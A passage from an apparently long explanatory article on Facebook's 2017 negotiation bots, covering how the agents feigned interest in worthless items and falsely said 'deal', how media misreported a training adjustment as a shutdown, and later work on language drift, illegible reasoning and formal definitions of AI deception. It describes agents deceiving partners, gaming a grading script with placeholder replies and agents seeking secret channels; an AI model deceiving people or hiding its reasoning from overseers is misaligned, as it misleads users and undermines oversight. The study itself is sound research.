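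Indifference explains a request for worthless books more easily than it explains an agent saying "deal" when it has not accepted the offer. The word earns no points by itself, so it helps only through its effect on the partner. It is also false, as anyone can see from the two messages without knowing what the items are worth to either side.

Yarats and Lewis found in 2018 that false agreement "only happened with the models using rollouts". This suggests that planning caused it, rather than RL or imitation alone, although the underlying model still had to produce the drafts. Yarats and Lewis used different networks from the 2017 ones and gave no counts for this behaviour.

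The 2017 paper prints three negotiations with people, and two contain milder versions of this. When a person insists on having the book, the agent answers "Ok. I will take the book and one hat". When another person needs all the books and something else, it answers "Ok" and offers one book and one ball. "Ok" is weaker than "deal", and people also use it just to acknowledge a message, so these may only be clumsy replies.

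Yarats and Lewis called false agreement effective against their models, but it was probably much less effective against people. The new terms were in the same message as the word "deal", so an attentive person could hardly miss them.

### Counts that would separate the explanations

FAIR published its code and the human dialogues with both players' values, so other researchers could do much of the missing work. They would first need to work out which split each message proposes. Yarats and Lewis trained a classifier for a similar task, predicting what deal the players would reach if the conversation stopped after a given message. Researchers could then find every negotiation in which an item was worthless to one side, count how often that side asked for it and how often it later gave it up, and record that side's score.

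| Explanation | Comparison | Expected result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copying people | People and the imitation model against the other agents | All ask for worthless items and drop them about equally often |
| Reward during RL | Imitation against RL, both without rollouts | The RL agent does it more |
| Selection by rollouts | The imitation model with and without rollouts | The agent with rollouts does it more |
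| Indifference | Openings that include worthless items against equally ambitious ones that don't | Including them brings no better deals |

More recent studies do publish numbers of this kind. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives a lie rate for each language model tested in business negotiations, from under 10% for some models to about 40% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses FAIR's game to compare models before and after training to follow instructions, and to compare the same models with and without an instruction to deceive.

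Counts alone would not show whether an agent asked for the books in order to concede them. Researchers could test the tactic by making the agent open half its negotiations with people by asking for only the items it values, and the other half by also asking for items worth nothing to it. If it got more of the items it values with the second opening, the tactic would have helped, though this would not settle whether the agent had used it deliberately.

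Researchers could test why the agent chose that opening by removing every simulated conversation that ended with the agent giving up the worthless item as a concession. They could then have the program choose again from the same drafts. If it still picked the greedy opening, the later "compromise" was not the reason for the choice.

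## How a training adjustment was reported as a shutdown

The press reported the feigned interest before the odd English. On 14 June 2017, the day Facebook announced the work, the news agency AFP reported in *Facebook gives bots ability to negotiate, compromise* (2017) that the bots could be "sneaky", but did not mention a new language. Quartz put the lying in the headline of the article that Stare Into the Lights My Pretties reposted, and International Business Times did the same in *Facebook taught AI to negotiate, compromise like humans and then it started to lie*.

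### June: "a buried line"

Adrienne LaFrance of The Atlantic focused on a different sentence, about agents diverging from human language. Poetry Foundation's *Machines Develop Non-Human Language* (2017), published on 16 June, quotes her opening, which calls that sentence "a buried line" that offers "a remarkable glimpse at the future of language". On 19 June, The Next Web's *Facebook's AI accidentally created its own language* (2017) described an "entirely new language" that the bots had created "without human input", though it also called the result mostly gibberish. In fact, the bots had learned every word they used from human dialogues.

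LaFrance's second article, on 20 June, printed the transcript of Alice and Bob. Poetry Foundation's *'balls have zero to me to me...'* (2017) reproduces the article's fair summary of the change: Facebook wanted bots that could eventually talk to its users, so the researchers "had to tweak their model". LaFrance also wrote that many readers had reacted to the first article with wonder and alarm, so some people were uneasy about the language weeks before anyone reported a shutdown.

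### July: from stopping the chatter to shutting down the AI

Wilson's article for Co.Design followed on 14 July. Two days later, Slashdot quoted its summary, which said that Facebook's researchers had realised that their bots "were chattering in a new language" and added, "Then they stopped it." The article itself gave a roughly accurate explanation, that Facebook had decided to require plain English because, in Lewis's words, "our interest was having bots who could talk to people".

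Wilson also introduced some errors. In the long extract that Snopes reprints, Wilson writes that the researchers discovered "a mistake in programming", although FAIR had described a training choice that turned out badly. Wilson also calls the two bots a "generative adversarial network", which is a different technique in which one network produces artificial examples and another tries to tell them from real ones. Bob's first line is given as "I can can I I everything else", which matches neither Lewis's slides nor LaFrance's transcript. Several later stories repeated this misquotation, which helps show where they got their material.

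The timing also mattered, because a story about Facebook losing control of its own AI fitted into a public argument between Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive. Sneha (2017) set out the timeline in *How The Story Of Facebook "Shutting" Its AI After Bots Invent Own Language Unfolded*, for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM. On 15 July, the day after Wilson's article, Musk told US state governors that AI was a "fundamental existential risk". On 24 July Zuckerberg called such doomsday talk "pretty irresponsible", and the next day Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited".

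Such stories began to appear within days. Digital Journal's *Researchers shut down AI that invented its own language* credited Co.Design for the facts, then raised the possibility that machines could overrule their operators, though it said there was "not yet enough evidence" for this. EEJournal ran a three-sentence version under the same title on 28 July 2017. IFLScience wrote that Facebook had "pulled the plug", and repeated part of Wilson's misquotation.

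Sneha traced most of the Indian coverage back to the dialogue published by Co.Design. Inquisitr used that dialogue in a story on 29 July, and Tech Times linked to the Inquisitr story in a report the next day. The wire agency IANS then cited Tech Times, and newspapers took the story from IANS. FactorDaily published a version of the wire story that began by linking the shutdown to Musk's warning. By the end of July, the technology site BGR had published *Facebook Engineers Panic, Pull Plug On AI*, which included Wilson's version of Bob's line.

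The table shows how the description of the researchers' action changed.

| Date | Source | What the researchers did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 June | Lewis and colleagues | Kept one model "fixed" and also trained the other "to produce humanlike language" |
| 20 June | The Atlantic, quoted by Poetry Foundation | "had to tweak their model" |
| 14 July | Co.Design, quoted by Slashdot | "stopped it" |
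| 28 July | EEJournal | "shut the system down" over "concerns we could lose control of AI" |
| 30 July | Tech Times, quoted by FactorDaily | "had to pull the plug" because "things got out of hand" |
| By 31 July | BGR | Panicked and had "no choice but to shut down the system" |

In Co.Design's summary, the "it" that researchers stopped was the chattering, but two weeks later, reports said they had shut down the whole system. EEJournal also gave a motive, fear of losing control, that appears nowhere in FAIR's account. BGR then presented the affair as news, suggesting that Zuckerberg might think differently about AI "after the events of this weekend", although FAIR had described both the problem and its solution more than six weeks earlier.

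Once the new wording was circulating, writers attributed it to the older source. On 31 July, SiliconANGLE's *Facebook shuts down AI that made up its own stupid-sounding language* (2017) credited Co.Design with reporting that Facebook had "pulled the plug". The next day, British papers covered the story widely. According to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots? THE TRUTH*, The Sun asked whether machines were taking over, and Australia's Seven News announced an "artificial intelligence emergency".

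### What FAIR had stopped

FAIR had already frozen one agent and trained the other on human text by 14 June, when Lewis and colleagues announced the results and released the code. At the end of July, while newspapers were reporting that Facebook had switched its AI off, anyone could download the software and train a pair of negotiators. Facebook had not withdrawn a product either, because the bots were a research project it had never offered to users.

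Lewis told Snopes, "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." Lewis said the aim had been to build bots that could communicate with people, and that in some experiments the bots weren't using English words as people do, "so we stopped those experiments" and used other techniques. Lewis called the drift "not important or particularly surprising". Lewis also said, somewhat loosely, that FAIR went on to reward the bots for correct English, but the paper describes no such reward, only the extra training on human text.

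The researchers did stop something, so Wilson's "stopped it" was defensible. He told Sneha that, as far as he understood, Facebook had reprogrammed the bots and had "probably" switched them off briefly to do so. The later headlines were wrong mainly in implying that a working system had become dangerous and that its makers had turned it off for that reason.

Batra addressed this in a Facebook post, which Sneha dates to 31 July. Business Standard's *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible* (2017), a wire story from IANS, quotes the post at length but dates it a day later. Batra wrote that adjusting an experiment's settings "is NOT the same as 'unplugging' or 'shutting down AI'". If it were, Batra added, every AI researcher would be shutting down AI "every time they kill a job on a machine". A job is a running program, and researchers end them all the time, often because the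 settings were poor. Snopes attributes almost the same sentences to Lewis.

Batra also pointed out in the post that agents inventing their own languages was an established research topic, with publications going back decades, and that agents often find "unintuitive ways to maximise reward". He called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" but declined to link to particular articles, for fear of prolonging a "cycle of quotes taken out of context".

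Even IANS's report of Batra's complaint begins by referring to Facebook "shutting down one of its AI systems", as if this had happened. It later repeats The Next Web's phrases from June about an entirely new language created without human input.

### The corrections

Corrections began almost at once. On 31 July, Gizmodo's *No, Facebook Did Not Panic and Shut Down an AI Program* (McKay, 2017) traced the story back through Co.Design to FAIR's announcement and compared its spread to "a game of content telephone". The Register and the BBC also published corrections that week. The BBC's Chris Baraniuk, quoted in The Drum's *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media*, wrote that the networks were trying to modify human language to interact more successfully, and that "whether their approach worked or not was another matter".

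The Independent amended *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking* (2017) after publication. In the original opening, which Kirkpatrick (2017) copied on 31 July in a piece with the same title, Facebook "has shut down two artificial intelligences". In the amended version, Facebook "abandoned an experiment", though the headline still contains the words "shut down". According to a note at the end, the programs were not doing the work required, and nobody was afraid of the results.

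These articles were right that nobody had panicked, but several got other things wrong. McKay repeated Co.Design's incorrect term "generative adversarial network" and treated the shorthand explanation as settled. The Register wrote that the researchers had found and fixed "a software bug". FAIR's account mentions no bug, and the claim seems to come from Wilson's "mistake in programming". Quartz's *Facebook didn't kill its language-building AI because it was too smart* suggested that the bots might have used "iii" to mean "want" or "orange", but the game had no oranges, and nobody had shown that any string had a fixed meaning. Quartz also wrote that Facebook had dropped this prototype and built a "smarter bot" that used English, whereas FAIR described a change in how it trained the agents.

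Baraniuk's version was better because it left open whether the odd language worked at all. Most of the others described a harmless, efficient language instead of a frightening, secret one, though the evidence for any language was very weak.

The corrections did not remove the original story either. A Fox News page dated 26 September, eight weeks after the corrections began, carried BGR's article under the title *Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI* (Wehner, 2017).

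### How much of the story came from FAIR

The journalists did not invent the idea of a private language. In the June announcement, Lewis and colleagues wrote that the agents had "developed their own language for negotiating", and that they had trained the model to produce humanlike language "to prevent the algorithm from developing its own language". A reporter who relied on that description would have written much the same thing.

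The researchers also encouraged this idea in interviews. Batra told Wilson that agents will "invent codewords for themselves", and gave the example of saying "the" five times. By the time of the scare, The Independent, Digital Journal and Gizmodo had published this remark, often right beside the transcript. Even while correcting the record for Snopes, Lewis said that the bots had "in some sense" a simple language. None of this suggests danger, but it gave reporters a striking claim from people who seemed certain to know. FAIR never published an analysis of the strings that could have supported the claim or shown that it was overstated.

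Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher then about to join Carnegie Mellon University, told The Register that the bots were "no more sentient than a bowl of noodles", but put some of the blame on corporate laboratories for "aggressively promoting their breakthroughs". Lipton said companies were publishing material that looked like journalism and making little effort to be objective. The Register noted that Facebook had recently advertised for an editor to run campaigns about its advances in AI.

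That criticism seems fair for the "own language" line and for Facebook's claim that its best agent matched human negotiators, but it doesn't apply to the shutdown. In June, LaFrance worked from the same announcement, spoke to the same laboratory and reported the adjustment correctly. The panic came from writers who were mostly rewriting one another's articles.

### The story in 2026

In February 2026 a new scare drew comparisons to the Facebook story. Moltbook, a Reddit-like site where only AI agents may post, had made headlines because some agents seemed to want encrypted channels or a secret language. Kahn went back to Batra, who had since co-founded a start-up that builds AI agents. Batra described "seeing that same movie play out over and over again".

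Kahn explains that the mechanism was different this time, because FAIR's agents were still in training, while the agents on Moltbook were finished language models that weren't learning from their conversations. The Moltbook agents probably wrote about secret channels because people had written so much about them, in science fiction and elsewhere. Some of the evidence was also doubtful. A researcher who looked into the three most widely shared screenshots linked two to people marketing AI messaging apps and found that the third showed a post that did not exist.

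Kahn's article firmly rejects the shutdown story but repeats a detail from the 2017 coverage. Its English translation of one of Bob's lines, about having three and leaving everything else, matches a sentence in Digital Journal almost word for word. Digital Journal had offered that sentence only as a "comparable" English phrase.

Batra also thought the Moltbook agents' training data must have included the 2017 articles about Facebook's bots and their private language. "At this point, we're hearing an echo of an echo of an echo," Batra told Kahn.

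## Later ways to improve bargaining without losing English

Six months after the Facebook paper, Yarats and Lewis published a redesign that separates strategy from wording. One part of the network chooses what a message should achieve, and another part writes it.

### A code for what a message does

The link between the two parts is a code, a number from 1 to 50. Nobody decides in advance what each code means. The meanings come out of the human dialogues in four steps:

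1. A classifier estimates what deal the players would make if they stopped after a given message.
2. For each human message, the program tries all 50 codes and keeps the one that best predicts the partner's reply and the likely deal. The network making these predictions receives only the codes, not the words.
3. A "writer" network learns to turn a code and the earlier messages into the message the person typed. It never receives the item values, so it has to rely on the code to know what to ask for.
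4. A "chooser" network learns which codes people's messages correspond to, given their item values and the conversation so far.

A code therefore groups messages by their effect rather than their wording. With two books, one hat and two balls in the pool, one code covers both "i would like the hat and 1 book" and an offer to keep the hat and give up one book and two balls, which would result in the same deal. When Yarats and Lewis learned the codes with a simpler method that skipped the second step, one code covered both "i need two books and the hat" and "i need the hat, you can have the rest", which look alike but leave the speaker with different items.

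Reinforcement learning then changes only the chooser. A high score obtained by luck can make the agent more likely to demand the hats, but it can't change how the writer phrases that demand. This protection is incomplete because an unusual series of codes could still lead to conversations unlike any in the writer's training data.

Yarats and Lewis compared training only the chooser with training every parameter, and plotted the best reward each method reached within a given limit on perplexity. Training the chooser alone gave higher rewards without the poor English, as perplexity stayed close to its human-like starting level. The agent also repeated itself less, sending the same message twice in 1% of its dialogues, compared with 12% under the 2017 method.

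The codes also improved planning. To get drafts that made different offers, the new agent simulated one draft for each of several codes. Against an opponent that didn't plan, it averaged 8.41 points, compared with 7.81 with ordinary rollouts and 5.08 without rollouts. But different codes can still produce the same offer, as two of the five that Yarats and Lewis illustrate do.

Even without planning or reinforcement learning, the agent with codes used stock replies such as "deal" or "ok" 245 times in 1,000 dialogues, compared with 815 times for its opponent, a similar network without codes. 60% of the agent's distinct messages were new, compared with 18% of its opponent's. The agent also contradicted itself more often, for example by demanding the hat and giving it away in the same message, but only in about 1% of messages.

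The tests with people covered three pairs of agents.

| Agent | Points against people | Language rating, out of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation, word by word | 5.30 | 3.56 |
| Imitation, with codes | 5.42 | 3.68 |
| RL, word by word | 6.01 | 3.52 |
| RL, with codes | 6.26 | 3.60 |
| Rollouts, word by word | 6.99 | 3.43 |
| Rollouts, with codes | 7.45 | 3.55 |
| Another person | 6.64 | 3.85 |

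The codes helped in every pair, but only slightly. Against the word-by-word model, the imitation agent with codes had scored 6.75 points, while a copy of the word-by-word model had scored 5.33. Against people, this lead of 1.4 points shrank to 0.1. The differences in language ratings are also small, and the paper's table gives no margins of error.

Rollouts lowered the language rating by 0.13 in both designs, more than reinforcement learning did, even though rollouts leave the network unchanged. So people were probably marking down the agents' behaviour as well as their English. If so, the ratings are an imprecise measure of drift.

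### Borrowing sentences from people

He et al. separated strategy from wording more completely, using a design closer to older negotiation programs. Hand-written rules translate each message into a rough "dialogue act", such as a proposal with a list of items, and a network picks the next act. The program then uses that act and the conversation so far to look up a sentence that a person typed in a similar situation, and fills in the new details. There are fewer than ten kinds of act, far fewer than in NegoChat, because an act only has to capture the main move.

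Reinforcement learning in this system affects only the choice of acts, so it can't create a new grammar. The table shows how four versions did against human workers in FAIR's game. The last column gives the workers' rating of whether their partner behaved like a reasonable person.

| Agent | Agent v. person | Agreement | Human-like, out of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RL on words | 2.9 v. 1.8 | 33% | 1.7 |
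| RL on acts | 3.3 v. 2.3 | 38% | 2.8 |
| RL on words, rewarded for equal scores | 5.7 v. 5.9 | 79% | 3.2 |
| Imitated acts plus hand-written rules | 5.2 v. 5.2 | 72% | 4.2 |

Choosing acts instead of words made the agent seem more human, but 62% of its negotiations still failed. Separating the choice of acts from the writing of sentences keeps the English from breaking down, but the agent still learned to insist on its offer because it practiced against an easy partner. The comparison also somewhat overstates the benefit of using acts, since the word-based agent lacked FAIR's updates on human text.

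The agent in the third row did surprisingly well. It worked directly with words and had no such protection, but it was rewarded for equal scores rather than for its own points. He et al. describe its conversations as natural, and it earned almost twice as many points as the agent trained to maximise them. Most of its offers were reasonable, so people accepted them. The same reward worked less well with acts, where the agent got 4.2 points to the person's 5.4.

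The agent in the last row estimated its partner's values from the conversation. When the two disagreed, it followed a rule to give up the item that seemed worth least to it relative to the item's value to the partner. This compromise rule made it the most human-like program in the test.

### Ten trillion codes

Fifty codes are enough for dividing a few books and hats, but perhaps not for richer conversations. In *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019) replaced the single code with ten symbols, each with 20 possible values, which allows about ten trillion combinations. Their network learned the symbols by reproducing human replies rather than by predicting what came after them. Again, reinforcement learning changed only the part that chose the symbols, but this time it used no human text.

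For comparison, they trained a word-by-word agent with FAIR's ratio of four reward updates to one imitation update. Both agents practised against the same simulated partner. In the table, "different replies" counts the distinct messages an agent used across all test scenarios.

| Agent | Perplexity | Points | Agreement | Different replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words, before RL | 5.23 | 3.75 | 59% | 109 |
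| Words, after RL | 8.23 | 7.61 | 86% | 5 |
| Codes, before RL | 5.35 | 2.65 | 41% | 58 |
| Codes, after RL | 6.14 | 7.27 | 87% | 202 |

The word-based agent won slightly more points using five different messages. It had learned to keep insisting on the hat and the ball, because the simulated partner eventually gave in. The agent with codes did nearly as well while asking about preferences, varying its offers and holding out for particular items. Zhao and colleagues didn't test either agent on people, who would probably have reacted very differently to the five messages.

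These results also suggest that FAIR's second safeguard was less reliable than it looked in 2017. With the same ratio, perplexity rose only slightly in FAIR's agents but by more than half here. The networks and other settings differed, so the ratio alone evidently doesn't determine how much the language changes.

Zhao and colleagues ran a second experiment on MultiWoz, a collection of dialogues in which people ask for travel and similar information. The agent wrote replies within existing conversations, with no partner responding to it, and a script checked whether the replies contained the requested information. Word-by-word training raised the success rate from 61% to 79%, but perplexity rose from 3.98 to 17.11. One reply consisted mostly of placeholders for train numbers, places and days, strung together to pass the script's check. So drift doesn't require two agents adapting to each other,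 and it will happen with a single learner if the scoring ignores grammar.

With codes, the success rate also reached 79%, and perplexity rose only from 4.05 to 5.22. Adding one imitation update for every 100 reward updates made the word-based agent's output readable again but lowered its reward.

### A penalty for moving away

Developers of large language models mostly chose a different remedy. They let the reward change the whole model but charge it for departing from the model they started with. Liao and colleagues describe this as a common guard against drift in games that use language, and cite FAIR's own 2022 program for the board game Diplomacy as an example. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and the simplest version of the training goal is:

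objective = average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ original model)

KL(trained ‖ original) = average of Σ [log p_trained(word) − log p_original(word)]

The sum is over the words of a text, and the average is over texts that the trained model writes. β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) used such a penalty in *IB-RL* when they trained current models on FAIR's game, with β at 0.02 and the starting model as the reference.

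If the trained agent writes a stray "i" with a probability of 50% at a point where the original would have done so 0.1% of the time, the difference in logarithms is 6.2. If it doubles the probability of "no" from 20% to 40%, the difference is 0.7. With β at 0.02 and a reward counted in points, one extra "no" would lower the reward by about 0.01 points. Ten stray words like the first would lower it by about 1.2 points, so the agent would benefit from writing them only if they improved its deal by more than that.

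This penalty is closely related to FAIR's practice of returning to human text. Lowering the imitation loss is mathematically equivalent to lowering a KL divergence measured in the opposite direction, from human text to the model. An imitation update trains the model to give a high probability to what people wrote in human conversations. It does little to train the model for a conversation that no person would have, such as one in which the partner has just written "to me to me to me". The KL penalty applies in any conversation the agent enters, and it requires only a copy of the original model, not human dialogues.

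The protection depends on the original model's predictions, however. Once a text has started looping, the original model may also give another repetition a high probability, and then the penalty for continuing is small. The penalty also applies to changes in strategy as well as wording. If the original model tends to say "deal" to bad offers, the agent is penalized for learning to refuse them, just as it is for odd grammar. Raising β therefore preserves the bad bargaining along with the English, while lowering it lets both change. FAIR faced the same tradeoff when it set the ratio of reward updates to updates on human text, and only the designs with a separate writer avoid it, at least in part.

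### Starting from a model that already writes well

Liao and colleagues began with GPT-3.5, which had learned from far more text than FAIR's networks, and gave it no examples of the game. In each of up to ten rounds, it played 500 games with itself and then learned to imitate the dialogues in which a player scored above average. They used neither human dialogues nor a KL penalty to keep its English from changing.

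The model still wrote English that people could negotiate in. Under the original scoring, its average score rose from 0.4 points to 5.8 against itself and from 0.8 to 4.9 against people. The ten rounds included 5,000 games, more than FAIR's agents had practised on, so a lack of practice doesn't obviously explain why the English survived. Liao and colleagues suggest that better language models may be more robust to the side effects of self-play, though they also think ten rounds may have been too few for the model to overfit to itself. Their method is also gentler, because it only imitates whole successful games and never makes the words of a failed game less likely.

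The model improved mostly at finishing games. At the start, GPT-3.5 invented items, contradicted itself and reached a valid deal with people only 13.3% of the time. In the games with people that ended in a deal, scores didn't improve with training. Only 49% of the trained model's games with people ended in a Pareto optimal deal. Its score of 4.9 points was also no better than the 5.2 scored by FAIR's small rollout agent in 2017, although the two tests used different workers, pay and rules for closing a deal.

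Its English narrowed too, with dialogues becoming shorter and the vocabulary smaller over the rounds. When both players instead received the combined score, the dialogues grew longer, perhaps because the players had a reason to tell each other everything. When one player's gain was the other's loss, self-play taught the models to reach agreements with themselves, but they routinely failed to reach them with people and didn't improve against GPT-4.

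More self-play didn't always improve results either. After training on 300 of FAIR's human dialogues, GPT-3.5 scored 4.8 against people. Two rounds of self-play raised this to 5.7, but a third lowered it to 5.5. A version trained on GPT-4's games fell from 5.8 to 3.6 in its third round.

Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, used reinforcement learning alone to train a model with four billion parameters to play the game competently. Its score rose from 0.583 to 0.656 on a scale from 0 to 1. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.2 scored 0.663.

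The older problem of learning one partner's habits remained. Wang and colleagues trained nine-billion-parameter Qwen-3.5 models, some against a frozen partner and some in pairs where both learned. They then measured how often each model reached a deal with its training partner, with a copy of itself, and with two large models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

| Training | Training partner | DeepSeek | GLM | Own copy |
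| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Against frozen Qwen | 89.7% | 59.6% | 79.4% | 56.3% |
| Against frozen DeepSeek | 86.4% | 86.4% | 88.4% | 46.2% |
| Both learn, first agent | 97.4% | 98.4% | 94.8% | 71.9% |
| Both learn, second agent | 97.4% | 92.7% | 92.9% | 70.6% |

This is the opposite of what FAIR found when both agents were learning. The pairs of learners did better with unfamiliar models than the agents trained with frozen partners did. They reached deals with those models over 90% of the time, which would be very unlikely if they were using a private code. But they started from far stronger models than FAIR's, were trained with a KL penalty for drifting, and sometimes practised against older versions of each other. Wang and colleagues also attribute the gap between 97.4% and about 71% to conventions that each learner had developed with its partner.

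These precautions mattered a great deal in their other task, in which a sales agent telephones a simulated car buyer. When they removed the older opponents and updated both sides in step, the sales agent's messages turned into repetitive templates after about 25 rounds. When they gave both sides one shared reward, the pair settled into habits that raised the reward without making real sales. The success rate with unfamiliar customers was 38.0%, compared with 89.6% when each side had its own reward.

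### Reasoning that no partner has to follow

In the bargaining game, what remains of the language problem is narrow vocabulary, stubbornness and habits that suit one partner. The problem is more obvious in the reasoning that current models write before they answer. Developers often train this reasoning with rewards that depend only on whether the final answer is correct, so a model can be rewarded even if nobody understands its reasoning, whereas a bargaining message must at least work on its recipient.

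Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that such rewards place no limit on how far the language can move from human usage. Training a model to imitate a fixed set of examples does limit drift, because a model that moved too far would predict the examples poorly. Batra made much the same point in 2017, when he said there was no reward for English. The proof shows only that drift can happen, and Sullivan and Koller cite evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model.

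Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift limits the reward, and conclude that developers may have to accept less readable reasoning to get better models. The proof doesn't fully support this conclusion, because they measure drift as the KL divergence from human text to the model, which counts the answer as well as the reasoning. To maximise its reward, a model must become completely certain of the best answer. Human answers vary, so the divergence grows without limit, even if the reasoning is all in plain English. They acknowledge that the answers alone can account for the drift in their theorem, but argue that on problems people can't solve, a model with human-like reasoning would have to attach right answers to wrong arguments. However, it could also write new, correct arguments in ordinary words.

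Their experiments are more direct evidence. They trained three small models on school mathematics problems, either to imitate worked solutions or with rewards for correct answers. Then they gave other models part of the reasoning, but not the problem, and had them guess the answer it was leading to. The Llama and Gemma models' reasoning was harder to follow when they were trained with rewards. In one example, a Llama model confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. For the Qwen model there was almost no difference.

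Sullivan and Koller think this is because the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering, while the other two had to learn something new and their language changed as they did. With only three models and one set of problems, that explanation is plausible but not established. Sullivan and Koller also found that Llama and Gemma models trained by reward each drifted in a different direction and had more trouble following one another's reasoning than models trained by imitation did, even when they had started from the same network.

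These small models remained fairly readable, but larger ones sometimes don't. Sullivan and Koller quote lines such as "But forging above" and "Ear illusions" from a piece of GPT-5's internal reasoning that the evaluation group METR uncovered. They also cite DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a 2025 model that switched between English and Chinese as it reasoned. When its developers added a penalty for mixing languages, the text became easier to read but performance fell. Bilingual people mix languages too, so it is unclear whether the model's switching should count as drift.

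Readable English can still be hard to follow. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore measures length, repetition and changes of direction, and tests whether a weaker model can continue the reasoning from partway through.

Some of the odd English now reaches users in the clipped style of Anthropic's Claude Code and other coding agents, which people call "Claudish". According to the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, the style packs complicated relationships into very short statements, with expressions such as "gated on" and "load-bearing". One translation tool turns "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" into "Only owners can merge." Sullivan and Koller treat this as language drift, though nobody has shown how much of it comes from training for reward. Whatever its cause, it is a real shorthand whose meaning readers can learn and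 check.

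## Whether the feigning counts as learned deception

Lewis and colleagues wrote that their agents had "learnt to deceive", but they did not define deception. In their printed example, only the hats were worth anything to the agent, but it first asked for four books as well and then gave them up. Philosophers and computer scientists define deception in several ways, and whether this exchange counts depends on the definition. Whether the agent had learned the behaviour is a separate question, because a program can mislead someone without having been trained to.

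### An offer is not a lie

The simplest defence of the agent is that it never said anything false, because it only proposed a split that included the books.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the most widely accepted definition of lying, which is to state something you believe to be false and intend someone else to believe it. People who only ask a question or give an order state nothing, so they aren't lying, and the same presumably goes for someone who makes an offer. By this standard, the 2017 headlines about a lying AI were wrong.

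Deception doesn't require a statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of packing a bag to make a thief believe, as part of a trap, that the owner is going on holiday, and wearing a wedding ring while unmarried. Asking for the books could similarly give the other person a false idea of how much the agent valued them.

On the traditional definition, deceiving people means intentionally causing them to hold a belief that one knows or thinks is false. An attempt that fools nobody is not deception, though a lie is still a lie even if nobody believes it. So it matters what the other person came to believe and whether the agent caused that belief on purpose.

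### What the other person believed

In the printed negotiation, the false belief would be that the agent valued the books. The paper doesn't report asking any participants what they thought their partner wanted. The person's acceptance doesn't show that they held this belief, since the second proposal gave them 6 points instead of 2 and they might have accepted it whatever they believed.

The agent certainly had room to mislead a human partner. The pool had four books, two hats and one ball, which together had to be worth 10 points to the agent. Only 12 sets of whole-number values fit, and the books are worth nothing in six of them. A person who thought all 12 equally likely would therefore have started out seeing a 50% chance that the agent didn't want the books.

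The agent's demand should have raised the other negotiator's estimate of how much it valued the books. When the agent then gave up all four books after one refusal, the negotiator could have concluded that it had never wanted them. The feint worked if the negotiator instead supposed that each book was worth 1 point to the agent and each hat 3, so that giving up the books meant dropping from 10 points to 6. Researchers could test which conclusion people draw by paying participants to guess their partner's values after each message.

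One deception in the experiment easily meets the traditional definition. FAIR told the people in its tests that they were negotiating with other people. The researchers knew this was false and presumably meant participants to believe it, and few participants seemed to doubt it.

### A test of intention for programs

It is harder to say what it would mean for a small neural network to do something on purpose. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed definitions that refer only to behaviour, so that they can apply to programs. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate them roughly as follows:

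- A player believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the claim was false.
- A player intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. To test this, suppose the outcome were guaranteed anyway. If the player would then be willing to switch policies, it intended the outcome.
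- One player deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the claim, and it does not believe the claim itself.

Their example is a small war game. An army has a 90% chance of being strong and is otherwise weak, and it can defend or retreat. An opponent sees only that choice and wants to attack only if the army is weak. The army gets 2 points if the opponent doesn't attack, plus 1 point if it defends when strong or retreats when weak.

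If a weak army retreats, the opponent attacks and the army gets 1 point. If it defends, the opponent mistakes it for a strong army and doesn't attack, and the weak army gets 2 points, so it defends. If the opponent were certain not to attack, the weak army would retreat and get 3 points, so its reason for defending is to prevent the attack. The opponent would attack if it knew the army was weak, so it holds a false belief. The bluff therefore counts as deception, although the army never states anything.

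FAIR's agent clearly didn't "believe" that the books were valuable, since its own values were part of its input and it gave all four away. Its intention is less clear. If it picked the greedy opening because its simulations showed that this made the final split more likely, with the hats going to the agent and the rest to the person, then it intended the person to accept that split. It would have had no such reason to open greedily if the person had been certain to accept either way. If both openings scored about the same and the agent picked one by chance, getting the person to accept was not its reason. The scores of the agent's ten drafts would help to decide this, but the paper doesn't print them.

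The person's belief must also have affected what they did. If they had realised that the books were worthless to the agent, they might have held out for one of the hats, which would have raised their score from 6 to 8. If they would have accepted the same deal anyway, the agent did not deceive them in this sense, whatever they thought about the books.

These definitions also give different results for FAIR's four agents, because they apply only to systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. The agents with rollouts qualify because they would choose another draft if the simulated partner reacted differently. The agent trained for reward also qualifies, because it would have learned other habits if its actions had had different effects during training. The plain imitation model doesn't qualify, because it writes what people tended to write regardless of the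 effect. The same feint, word for word, could therefore be deception by one agent and not by another.

Sahbane and colleagues turned the definition into a program that checks every possible situation in a small game. Running it requires knowing how the other player would respond, which nobody knows for a person. But FAIR's agents practiced against software, an imitation model, so researchers could in principle run a similar check on the self-play games, though it would show only whether the agents deceived that model.

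They also compared two ways to prevent deception. The first trains a player as if it could not influence the other player's decision. This stopped the bluff in the war game, but the player learned nothing useful in another game, where influencing the other player was the only way to score. Bargaining also depends on influencing the other player. The second method, which rejects any policy that fails the deception check, produced the best honest policy in both games.

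### Deception without intention

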